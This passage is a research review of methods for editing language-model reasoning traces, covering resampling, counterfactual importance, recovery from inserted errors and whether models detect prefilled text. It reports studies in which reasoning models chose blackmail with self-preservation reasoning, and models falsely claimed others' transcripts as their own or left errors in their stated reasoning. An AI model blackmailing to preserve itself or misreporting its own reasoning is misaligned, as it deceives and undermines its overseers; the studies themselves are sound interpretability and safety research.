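On their conference slides, Macar and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of off-policy edits to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". These are different explanations, because a model can ignore an irrelevant sentence without detecting that someone else wrote it, just as it might ignore an irrelevant sentence of its own.

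There is evidence that models do react differently to their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all probability to one next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the effect cannot come from one model writing more predictable text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, before training as an assistant, did not have lower entropy on its assistant version's text than on other models' text.

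Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected each incoming token was, which influences the entropy of what follows. An unlikely insertion may therefore make a model's next words less predictable. Edited continuations would then vary more, and some answers would flip because the sentence was unexpected rather than because of what it means. The signal doesn't explain why a model would ignore the sentence. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) records that some models also state explicitly that inserted text is not theirs.

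The gap in entropy was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. That may be why authorship hardly mattered in an experiment by Garcia on Qwen2.5-3B. The model followed a wrong answer line 69% of the time after its own correct steps and 63% of the time after steps written in advance, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment changed only who wrote the steps, and the wrong answer line was inserted in both conditions, so the result provides little evidence about whether foreign text as such has less effect.

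In another *Thought Branches* test, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write the inserted sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could favour likely wording. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens. But if making the text more likely doesn't remove the difference in effect, that difference may come from what the sentences mean.

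In a 2026 comparison of ways to steer reasoning models, predetermined insertions steered behaviour more than resampling did. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because the two studies resampled differently. The comparison only redrew text until certain keywords had disappeared, so the model could express the same idea in other words, and nothing favoured a sentence that took the reasoning in a new direction. Macar and colleagues kept only candidates with a chosen meaning, such as doubt. Rejecting particular words can be a weak intervention even if selecting on-policy text by its meaning is a strong one.

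### The same problem with deleted pixels

The worry about unnatural edits is older than reasoning models. To find out which parts of an image matter to a classifier, researchers often blank out the pixels that seem important and measure how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels. Accuracy might fall because the pixels carried information or because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on.

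They showed how large that shift can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in a large image collection with a uniform value. A classifier trained on intact images dropped from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images evidently still held most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop came from their being unlike the images the first classifier was trained on.

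Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new model after each round of deletions. The researchers checked it on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs were informative, deleting the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began deleting the informative inputs. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias in ROAR related to blurriness. ROAR also tests a new model instead of the one the researcher set out to explain, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

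Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the original objection incomplete. For one trained model, they argue, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model. In their view, the problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, the score also depends on chance factors such as the random initialization of its weights.

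One example is a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and compares the predictions. The mask token never appeared during this training, so the classifier's prediction for it is largely arbitrary, and every importance score depends on that prediction.

An off-policy edit to a trace has a real effect on the model, but it is a mistake to assume that the model's own text would have had the same effect. For instance, the adding-mistakes test shows how a model handles another model's mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles its own mistakes, which may be subtler and fit better with the surrounding steps.

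Hase and colleagues propose adding examples with most of the words removed to the training data, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This lowered their models' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. For a large reasoning model, this training would be expensive and would again change the model under study. Resampling does not change the model, and it brings the edit closer to what the model would write.

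Plausible replacements also have drawbacks. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text. One averaged the classifier's predictions over likely substitutes from a language model, and it often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method. They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the input is more unusual for the model. Accuracy may also fall because a likely substitute adds its own meaning, as when "awful" replaces "wonderful" in a film review. A resampled sentence can likewise add new content to a trace while removing the old.

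Resampling also can't easily produce text that the model rarely writes. If a model makes a particular arithmetic slip once in 1,000 attempts, an experimenter needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a rare mistake, an off-policy insertion may be the only practical test.

### Ideas that return after deletion

Hooker and colleagues also noted that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are deleted. This problem is worse in a reasoning trace, because the model can write the missing information again, for example by redoing a deleted check a few sentences later.

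Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a resilience score. They studied it in four open reasoning models, with 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the trace at the target sentence and let the model continue from there.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the target.
3. If its similarity is above a threshold, cut the trace at that sentence, add one to the score and let the model continue again.
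4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or when the number of rounds reaches a set limit.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest scores, between about 1 and 4. If an idea returns with probability r after each deletion, its average score is r/(1 − r), ignoring the limit. Scores of 1 and 4 would then mean return probabilities of 50% and 80%. Even the ideas that were easiest to remove may have come back at least half the time, so a single deletion would often have failed.

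The score also depends on how much text follows the cut. Suppose an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of exceeding the similarity threshold. At least one of 20 later sentences will do so 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 will do so 63% of the time. Sentences near the start of a trace may therefore seem more resilient than those near the end, which would inflate the scores of sentence types that tend to come early.

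The researchers use the same procedure for a stricter version of counterfactual importance, which they call counterfactual++. The ordinary measure requires only that the replacement sentence differ from the original. The stricter one also requires that nothing similar appear later:

importance++ = KL( p(A | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) )

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tⱼ is the sentence at position j in the new trace, and A is the outcome. Under the ordinary measure, all sentence types had similar importance in the blackmail scenario. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan had more influence, while those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The researchers take these low scores as evidence that such sentences don't drive the blackmail.

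Those figures are surprisingly small. With two possible outcomes and 100 continuations on each side, noise alone would produce an average of about 0.01. Either the researchers pooled many more continuations or the outcome hardly varied at those points. If the model was going to choose blackmail almost every time, saturation would hide any effect of the sentence. But a separate test supports the researchers' reading, because inserting self-preservation statements, whether off-policy or resampled, barely changed the blackmail rate.

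### Selecting traces by what happens later

The stricter measure selects continuations by something that happens after the edit, which statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the danger with an invented trial of a civics course that aims to raise voter turnout. If the researchers look only at students who report little interest in politics after the course, those who took it are students whom even the course couldn't interest, while those who didn't take it also include students whom the course would have interested. The students who didn't take the course may therefore vote more, and the course would then seem to have lowered turnout. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

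The same thing can happen in a trace. In an invented example, an experimenter removes a sentence that proposes a check, and the check has no effect on the answer. Half the continuations run into difficulty and end correctly 60% of the time, while the other half run smoothly and end correctly 95% of the time, so the overall rate is 77.5% with or without the sentence. But a model in difficulty is more likely to think of the check again. Suppose the idea returns in 80% of the difficult continuations and 20% of the smooth ones.

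If the experimenter keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns, four-fifths of them are smooth, and 88% end correctly. Comparing 88% with 77.5% gives a KL divergence of 0.036, although the true effect is zero. The difference in accuracy would even suggest that checking does harm.

Macar and colleagues' repeated resampling reduces this bias. When the idea returns, the procedure cuts the trace at that point and keeps the earlier text, so a trace that has run into difficulty stays in the experiment. The bias comes back if the procedure stops too soon. In the example, a limit of three rounds would still give a rate of 83%, while ten rounds would lower it to about 78%. Reporting how many traces reached the limit, and how they differed from the rest, would show how serious the problem is.

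An experimenter can avoid this selection by checking each new sentence as the model writes it. If a sentence repeats the forbidden idea, the experimenter redraws only that sentence and lets the model continue, without discarding any traces. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 77.5%. The method still fails if, at some point, every redraw repeats the forbidden idea, and a filter based on similarity will miss some paraphrases.

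Redrawing sentences doesn't help when the forbidden idea is almost the same as the outcome. A model that sends a blackmail email usually states the plan first, so excluding every trace that states the plan excludes most of the traces that end in blackmail. Planning sentences therefore get a high score almost by definition. A verification step that repeats the answer has the same problem. If the experimenter bans everything similar to "322 − 38 = 284", hardly any trace can still reach 284, even if the check contributed little.

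## Seven kinds of disruption and how models recover from them

A model can write a deleted idea again, or correct or ignore an inserted error, and in each case its final answer may stay the same. Von Recum and colleagues studied this recovery in about 2.9 million continuations from nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science questions and 326 logic puzzles, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's own correct trace at the paragraph break nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven edits. The same model then continued each edited trace eight times.

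### The seven edits

| Group | Edit | What happens to the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Correct step | Another model adds the next step |
| Benign | Paraphrase | Another model rewrites the whole prefix |
| Neutral | Random characters | Stray characters fill a third of the last step |
| Neutral | Wikipedia text | An unrelated paragraph replaces the last step |
| Adversarial | Wrong step | Another model adds a plausible but faulty step |
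| Adversarial | False fact | Another model adds an invented mathematical statement |
| Adversarial | Unrelated opening | The start of reasoning on another topic replaces the last step |

In one problem, the goal is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The correct step is to write the new number as 500 + 10a + b. The Wikipedia paragraph is about slavery and the US Constitution. The false fact is that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front.

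However, the published example of a wrong step contains no mistake. It describes the new number as both 500 more than the original and 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem. The researchers checked the quality of the paraphrases but report no such check for the wrong steps. If many of these steps were correct, the models would seem to recover from errors that did not exist.

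The researchers score each edited prefix by whether at least one, at least five, or all of its eight continuations are correct. They mainly use the at-least-five criterion, called majority robustness, which a model can fail by chance if it solves a problem only some of the time.

### Accuracy after each edit

The models usually reached the right answer regardless of the edit. The table averages the mathematics results over the nine models. Judging by the reported standard deviations, the accuracies are shares of individual continuations that were correct, not majority-vote scores. The last column gives the median model's change in trace length from its original trace.

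| Edit | Correct after a cut at 10% | Correct after a cut at 90% | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96.0% | 98.5% | +6% |
| Paraphrase | 86.5% | 96.3% | −37% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% | +18% |
| Wikipedia text | 90.7% | 92.3% | +158% |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% | +16% |
| False fact | 96.1% | 98.1% | +20% |
| Unrelated opening | 86.2% | 93.5% | +35% |

The correct step is the best comparison for the wrong step, because both edits insert one step written by the same outside model at the same point. Accuracy after the two edits differed by less than one percentage point. Unrelated openings lowered accuracy far more, mainly because one model, EXAONE-Deep-32B, solved only 48.7% of the problems when the unrelated opening came early.

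von Recum and colleagues conclude that early edits do more harm and that larger models recover better. In the family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen, accuracy after an early wrong step was 81.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, 96.8% at 7 billion, 98.8% at 14 billion and 97.5% at 32 billion. Timing had the opposite effect on QwQ-32B for some edits. Its accuracy after Wikipedia text was 84.7% at the earliest cut and 76.5% at the latest.

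### No unedited continuations

The study reports no continuations from unedited prefixes, so its accuracies have no null rate to compare with, and both conclusions are less certain than they look. Even without an edit, regression to the mean would make some continuations fail, especially when a weak model restarts from a short prefix. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 85.1% of the problems after an early correct step and 96.2% after a late one, so most of its failures after an early wrong step may come from restarting rather than from the error.

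Subtracting the correct-step result removes much of this background. After this subtraction, the wrong step at the earliest cut lowers accuracy by 3.5 points for the smallest model and by 0.2 to 1.3 points for the other three Qwen distillations. This suggests that the smallest model is more fragile, but by much less than the raw accuracies imply. The subtraction can't show whether a foreign step is itself harmful, because both arms contain one.

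In another test, the researchers had one model continue another's edited trace. The smallest model met the majority criterion on 65.3% of its own traces and 67.1% of QwQ-32B's, while QwQ-32B met it on 99.3% of its own and 97.1% of the smallest model's. Success depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model wrote it. This is equally consistent with an ability to repair damage and an ability to solve the problem again from the question.

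In a harder test on the logic puzzles, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy barely changed, from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Inserting five correct steps instead would show how much of that decline comes from the errors rather than the interruptions.

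The effect of model size also depends on the type of edit. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which tested 13 models, found that larger models coped much better with mathematical errors, only slightly better with skipped steps, and no better with redundant information.

### Unused or repaired

An unchanged answer can mean that the model never used the damaged step, or that it noticed the damage and redid the work. In the seats example, suppose the experimenter changes the first line to 14 × 23 = 332 and deletes the rest. Three continuations could all end in 284:

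- The model writes "322 − 38 = 284" and never mentions 332.
- The model writes "Wait, 14 × 23 is 322" and goes on from there.
- The model computes 332 − 38 = 294, checks the multiplication, finds the slip and corrects the answer.

All three count as no answer flip. Yet in the third, the model used the wrong figure and a verification step rescued the answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. It counts how many of the words and numbers found only in the edited step reappear in the continuation. More of them reappeared when the error reached the answer than when the model bypassed it, so the count is useful for separating those two outcomes. The paper also argues that whenever the model recovers, the written reasoning did not determine the output. This is reasonable for silent bypass but wrong for self-correction,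 because there the model responds to the damaged step and the text of its correction can supply the answer.

Trace length is a second clue, because redoing work takes tokens. In eight of the nine models that von Recum and colleagues tested, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 3 to 18 percentage points more than a correct step did, and a false fact lengthened it by 5 to 52 points more. Accuracy was almost the same after all three edits. So the models seem to have reacted to at least some of the errors and worked around them, which the answers alone would not show.

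Changes in trace length, like changes in accuracy, need a comparison arm. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces 331% to 625% longer under every edit, including 404% longer after a correct step. A correct step leaves no damage to repair, so something about restarting the trace is a likelier cause. This model and the smallest one, whose traces grew by 665% after Wikipedia text, account for much of the study's headline increase of more than 200% for that edit. The reference traces are also slightly short because the researchers discarded the longest 2%.

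The percentages are relative to the whole trace, so they understate how much the continuation has grown. If the cut is at 90% and the trace ends up 20% longer, the last tenth has tripled in length. Comparing the lengths of edited and unedited continuations from the same cut would be clearer.

Neither clue catches every repair. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer but left the error in their reasoning, which the paper calls hidden self-correction. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on these problems and 81.9% on harder ones. An experimenter who searches only for "wait" would count recoveries in Qwen3-4B but miss most of those in the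 DeepSeek-R1 models.

Researchers need to read the continuation to see whether a model recovers from an error, even if they also ask it to find the error. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B located the first mistake in only 17.5% of traces with mistakes in logical deduction, yet it solved 93.1% of the logic puzzles after an early wrong step. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the model often recovered without being able to say what was wrong.

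Recovery from a single inserted error is also weak evidence of how well a model recovers from its own errors on problems it may not be able to solve. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents using desktop software and websites. The agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on the desktop and 32.8% of 201 errors on the web. When the agent visibly recognised a desktop error, 73.3% of recoveries took at most two further steps, so an experiment that stops sooner would miss many of them.

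### Expressions of doubt

von Recum and colleagues attribute recovery largely to short expressions of doubt such as "Wait, no". A language model judged whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit indicated an error or irrelevant material in the earlier text. It said yes for 15.3% of sentences in random passages from unedited traces. The share jumped immediately after an edit, most of all after neutral and adversarial ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

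The jump is probably real, but the baseline is unreliable. In a validation test, the classifier wrongly flagged 24 of 200 sentences that expressed no doubt. At that error rate, a reading of 15.3% would correspond to a true share of only about 4%. Two of the ten largest groups of "doubtful" sentences were ordinary mathematics, such as a statement about greatest common divisors. The baseline passages also came from random places, while the edited ones all followed a restart, which might itself prompt a model to reassess its work.

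Doubt doesn't always mean the model has found an error, either. After the correct step in the two-digit problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and tested it with the number 23. A count of doubtful sentences would include this passage, even though the model was confirming the step.

Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that ended correctly, but the link could be stronger in traces where something has gone wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that self-correction was only modestly associated with accuracy overall, but among traces with at least one detected failure, the recovery rate was 39 points higher in those with self-correction. Part of that difference may reflect easier problems, on which a model's attempts at correction are more likely to succeed.

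Adding doubt by hand is a better test. On the logic puzzles, the researchers appended "Wait" after each edit. This raised majority robustness by 20.5 points after an early unrelated opening, so the word evidently helps a model that has been drawn onto another subject. The gain was only about one point after an early wrong step or false fact, but there was little room for improvement in those cases, so it is harder to tell from these puzzles whether the word helps with errors. Doubt can also make a model reconsider without enabling it to find the right answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), inserted expressions of uncertainty steered four open models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located for them.

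### Why paraphrase is not a neutral control

In this study, subtracting the effect of a paraphrase from that of an inserted error would make the error look beneficial, since accuracy after an early cut was 86.5% with a paraphrase and 95.3% with a wrong step. An experimenter might make this comparison to isolate the effect of the error, because a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

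The paraphrases removed hesitation along with the original wording. The classifier flagged hesitation in 6.8% of sentences in the rewritten prefixes and 7.6% in the text that followed, about half the usual share. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the more assertive style, stopped sooner and made more mistakes.

That account doesn't fit every model. Paraphrasing shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 44% on average, yet its accuracy stayed at about 99%. Llama-Nemotron-8B's traces became 238% longer, and its accuracy after an early paraphrase was only 80.4%. Restoring some doubt by adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase didn't undo most of the damage either. It improved majority robustness on the logic puzzles by 3 points, when about 11% of individual continuations were failing. But one word may be too little to reverse a change of style, so suppressed doubt remains a plausible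 partial explanation.

The paraphrase rewrites the whole prefix, while the other edits alter or add to its end. The rewriting model is also instructed to stop before the final answer if the trace already contains one, so a late paraphrase may delete both the answer and any check that followed it.

Paraphrasing also changes some of the meaning. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the mathematics paraphrases and 92% of the logic ones equivalent to the originals, but even small changes can matter. In the two-digit problem, the original trace writes the number as 10a + b, leaves open whether there is a simpler way, and ends with "Let me see." The paraphrase replaces that open question with a decision to call the number N, which is a step of reasoning.

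A closer control would reword only the step under test, keep its hedges and unanswered questions, and leave the rest of the prefix unchanged. Inserting a correct step from another model already comes nearer to this, although it adds new content.

### When the model has no room to recover

These recoveries all depend on letting the model continue. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead had models answer directly from an altered trace. They used 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages and compared removing the last third of the trace with changing a number in its last sentence. The table shows the loss of accuracy averaged over the languages, and its last column shows how often the answer matched the inserted number.

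| Model | Last third removed | Number changed | Answer matches the inserted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 24 points | 48 points | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 20 points | 48 points | 49% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 26 points | 44 points | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 points | 18 points | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63 points | 12 points | 6% |

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly did better after truncation than after an error. English was an exception for two of them, including R1-Qwen-32B, which lost 26 points after truncation and 16 after an error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that these models can finish the reasoning internally when text is missing but tend to copy a wrong result when one is present. The high matching rates support the claim about copying.

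However, the edits are not equally strong. Truncation removes information, while the changed number adds a competing answer where a model is likely to pick it up, so the comparison can't show whether models depend more on a step being present than on it being correct.

Five of the distilled models appear in both studies, and their results suggest that being able to continue reasoning may matter a lot. R1-Qwen-7B lost 74 points in English when it had to answer straight after the changed number. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, it solved 99.2% of competition problems after a wrong step was inserted 90% of the way through its reasoning. R1-Qwen-32B also solved 99.2% in that experiment, but it lost only 16 points in English. The problems and errors differ between the studies, but a gap as large as R1-Qwen-7B's is hard to explain unless the model repairs errors as it continues.

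The Qwen3 models reverse the pattern, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to contamination, meaning that the models saw these problems in training. Memorised answers would explain why changing a number had little effect, but not why removing the last third of the trace lowered scores by over 60 points, since a model that remembers the answer shouldn't need the trace. Removing the first third lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 62 points in English, but R1-Qwen-32B's by only 2. Perhaps the shortened traces stopped the Qwen3 models from putting an answer in the box that the scoring required. Counting the responses without a boxed answer would test this.

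## Models that recognise text they did not write

A model may keep its answer after an edit because it treats the inserted text as foreign, even when there is no error to repair. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tests how often this happens. A prefill is text that an experimenter places in the model's turn so that the model continues as if it had written it. Sentences inserted into a trace and prefixes resubmitted by the experimenter are both prefills.

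The study measures two reactions, detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly reports that someone else inserted part of its earlier text. Resistance means that the continuation moves away from the prefill's position and back towards the model's usual answer, whether or not the model comments on the prefill.

### A benchmark of everyday preferences

The researchers wanted questions that neither safety training nor factual knowledge would settle. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, and about half remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model under test chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions passed.

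They then inserted text in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, they inserted a passage that breaks off mid-sentence, so that the model has to continue it.
- In the direct answer, they supplied the first 25 words or so of the reply.
- In an earlier turn, they supplied a complete reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

The text either supported the model's usual choice (same direction) or opposed it (opposite direction). Both kinds had the same format and source, so a difference in results between them should come from the direction.

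After each reply, the model had to say whether all its earlier text was its own. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models are biased towards "yes" when asked whether they detected tampering. The researchers therefore also asked about unedited replies and calculated the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ [Pr("not me" | text inserted) + Pr("me" | nothing inserted)]

When the inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice, Opus 4.5 distinguished edited from unedited replies with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It never flagged an unedited reply as edited, so it must have flagged about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions.

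Opus 4.5 had written these insertions in separate runs, where it was told to argue for a given option. They were still off-policy, because it would rarely have argued that way if given only the question. In a further test, the researchers gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate when writing the insertions. This closer imitation removed most of the detection, which fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for direct answers and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance also fell, but by less.

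### A weak link between detection and resistance

Across the eight models, three places and two directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. The researchers conclude that the two are partly separate. For Opus 4.5 and opposing text in the reasoning, the reported rates imply the following split:

| | Flags the text | Does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its usual answer | 24% | 25% |
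| Follows the inserted text | 11% | 40% |

The table shows a stronger link between flagging and resisting insertions than the overall correlation of 0.08 does. Opus 4.5 flagged about half of the insertions it resisted and about a fifth of those it followed, a correlation of roughly 0.3. The overall figure compares average rates across models and settings, and half of those settings use same-direction text, which gives the model little to resist. It doesn't show that flagging and resisting are unrelated within one model.

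Resistance may also lead to detection. The question about authorship came after the reply, so a model that had abandoned the inserted position could detect that its reply contradicted the earlier text and infer that someone had tampered with it. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, half of its explanations for flagging earlier turns cited such a contradiction.

What the text argued for and how it was written had different effects. Opposing text multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32.4, depending on the model, but multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection by only 1.7. Having another model reword the text multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7 and had no consistent effect on resistance. In Gemini 3 Flash, however, detection depended on whether the text was opposing, not on whether it had been reworded.

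The direction of the inserted text affects resistance partly because of how resistance is defined. A model that ignored every insertion and always gave its usual answer would count as resisting all opposing text and no agreeing text, without recognising that any of it was inserted. The effect of rewording on detection doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of what the models react to.

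### Returning to the usual answer without comment

A model can depart from inserted text without recognising that the text is not its own. The original question is still in the context, and the insertion only shifts the probabilities of what comes next. If the model assigns one option a high probability given the question alone, a short argument for the other may not change its choice.

Other results in the study fit this explanation. Opus 4.5 resisted opposing reasoning much more often when it had chosen an option more consistently beforehand, but its detection accuracy stayed about the same. On a second set of questions, about morality and power-seeking, its resistance rose to 86.8% while its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%. When it resisted, Opus 4.5 almost never described the inserted text as someone else's. It typically blamed the wording of the question or called the inserted answer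 its own mistake.

In one everyday example, the inserted text praised a weekend in the city. Opus 4.5 first continued the praise, mentioning a hidden jazz club and a cosy café, then described the countryside and chose the countryside instead. When asked afterwards, it said it had written the whole reply, including the inserted text.

An answer-flip test would record no flip here, so the experimenter might conclude that the inserted text had no effect, even though it shaped the first part of the reply. With opposing reasoning, Opus 4.5's answer would flip in about 51% of trials. In the rest, the answer could stay the same because the model had a strong prior preference, rejected a weak argument as it might reject one of its own, or recognised the text as foreign. Only the last explanation means the edit failed to pass as the model's own reasoning, and it would make written reasoning look less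 influential than it is.

Dropping the flagged trials would raise the flip rate from 51% to about 62%, but it would not solve this problem, because the flags came after the replies and partly depended on them. Selecting trials by flag therefore also conditions on something that happens after the edit.

Reading the continuations is of limited help. Among the replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted opposing reasoning, a judge model found no acknowledgement of the inserted position in 34.9% and a turning phrase such as "actually" in 71.5%. The judge's instructions made these labels mutually exclusive, but the shares add up to more than 100%, so both are approximate.

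A same-direction insertion, where the inserted text reaches the same result as the original, is a more useful comparison. In the seats example, suppose an experimenter replaces the model's check with another model's check, which reaches 294, and the answer stays at 284. The experimenter could also insert a check by that other model which correctly reaches 284. If the model redoes this correct check more often than its own, something about the writing is affecting it. If it redoes only the wrong check, the error is the more likely reason the answer stayed at 284.

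Experimenters should wait until the model has answered before asking whether it wrote the text, because the question could make it more resistant to the inserted text. When researchers warned Opus 4.5 beforehand that its text might contain insertions, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points.

### Task success and hidden tags

Preferences are a simple setting, so the researchers also ran a test with long transcripts in which six models had tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Each model had to say whether a transcript was its own. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80.0% with one wording of the question and 53.7% with another that didn't mention insertion.

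GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the repair had worked than if it had failed. Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, in which models tended to claim text they rated as higher in quality.

This matters for edited traces because corrupting a step often turns a success into a failure. A model that labels the edited trace as not its own may be responding to the failure rather than the edit. The model's own failed traces would be a fairer comparison than its successful ones.

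Another clue came from Inspect, the program that ran the evaluations. Inspect stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When it reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to certain other models, it added the identifier to the text between hidden tags. The researchers could see the tags only in the raw requests, not in Inspect's normal transcript view. Opus 4.5 received the tags in its input and in some cases cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages.

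On chat transcripts, Opus 4.5's attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. With about 100 transcripts in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the SWE-bench transcripts, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with 47 in each group, that difference could easily be noise.

A sham edit tests for such effects. The experimenter cuts a trace, restores the same text and sends it through the same software as the edited traces. If its continuations differ from those of the unedited trace by more than sampling noise, the procedure has changed something. This comparison would also reveal a lost line break or a reformatted tool output. The sham edit is one arm of a full design and does not replace the others.

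A sham edit can fail to reveal an artefact that depends on where the text came from. Inspect added the tags to messages from GPT-5.2, so a sham edit that restored Claude's own messages would not have revealed them. The experimenter also needs to compare the raw requests for edited and unedited runs.

Visible formatting raises the same problem. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But the published examples of its unedited replies contain that tag too. If all the unedited replies did, the tag alone can't explain how the model told inserted reasoning from its own, despite its explanations. Running the test with and without the tag would show how much the tag affects detection.

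### Recognition inside the model

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's entropy was three to four times lower on its own text than on other text, which suggests how a model might react to foreign text without reporting it. Llama-3.1-70B also had lower entropy on the same passages when they appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. Pasting a trace into a user message and asking the model to continue it is therefore not equivalent to restoring the trace in the model's own turn.

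The researchers also tested text that conflicts with what the model was about to write. In one pair, an open-ended prompt asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the other prompt asks it to describe haggis. They started both replies with "Haggis is", which the model had itself produced for the haggis prompt. In all eight pairs, the continuation had higher entropy after the open-ended prompt.

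Part of the difference could come from the prompts, since an open question may allow more varied replies. The version of the model without chat training showed the opposite pattern, which is some evidence against this explanation. A closer control would start the open prompt's reply with the food the model would have chosen anyway.

To study explicit reports, the researchers told the model that someone else might have written the start of its reply, and asked it to judge at the end whether someone had. After the model had answered, but before it gave its verdict, they replaced the stored internal values for the user's prompt with those from the paired prompt, leaving the written reply unchanged.

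With a haggis opening after the open prompt, the model correctly reported a prefill, but it stopped doing so when the researchers swapped in the stored values from the haggis prompt. Across five topics, the probability of reporting a prefill started between 0.56 and 0.99 and fell to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model falsely report a prefill on all eight topics, but only at some of the timings the researchers tried.

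The model thus seems to compare its reply with a stored plan when someone asks about that reply. The researchers also split the change into two parts. The part along the model's internal signals for surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, but the rest reversed it. Explicit detection therefore appears to use a different mechanism from the one that changes the entropy. This supports measuring detection and behaviour separately, though higher entropy is not the same as resistance, and the experiment covered one model and simple prompts.

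It also fits how rarely models mention tampering unprompted. In another test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 14 models continued the same conversations, most of which contained one replaced reply. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. This included Claude Opus 4.6, although when asked directly, it rated a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time.

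### True edits and visible imitations
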